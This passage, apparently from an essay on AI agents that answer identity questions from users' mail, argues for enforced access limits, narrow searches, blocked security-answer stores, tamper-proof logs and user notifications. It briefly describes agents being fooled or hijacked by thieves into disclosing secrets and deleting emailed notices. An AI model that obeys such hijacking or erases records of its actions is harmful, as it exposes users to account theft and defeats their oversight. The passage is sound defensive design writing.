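Kirk and Daly prefer limiting what an agent can access to improving the model's judgment, because "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." Their argument suits Okta's business, but it is hard to fault. Software outside the model can enforce such a limit even when a thief has fooled or hijacked the agent. Ahmed and colleagues tested a policy that was only an instruction, which a model can fail to follow, so their results don't show how well an enforced limit would work.

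In case A, the app could let the agent search only for receipts and card notifications from February to April. The agent could then find the hotel, but not a ten-year-old message to a sister about a dog. The app should also block any note or password manager entry where the user keeps security answers. The search could still turn up the dog's name on a vet's invoice from March, and it would miss the hotel receipt if the user had booked in January.

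The agent then has to pass questions about the pet to the user. This is little trouble for most people but, like any handover, it doesn't work for those who can't remember the answer.

### Keeping a record and telling the user

The agent can also log each identity question, who asked it and what it replied, and notify the user immediately. A message such as "I told the bank that your March hotel was in Lisbon" would cause almost no tasks to fail. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Goel and Gurevych measure how much harm such a notice prevents. The notice comes after the disclosure, so it helps only if the user reads it in time to warn the bank and register a different answer before a thief uses the old one.

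The log has to be somewhere the agent can't alter. The agents that Wu and colleagues hijacked could have permission to delete mail as well as send it, so a thief might use one to delete an emailed notice. A notification from the app to the user's phone is safer, as long as the agent can't dismiss it. The app should ask the user before the agent gives out the pet's name, instead of reporting it afterwards.
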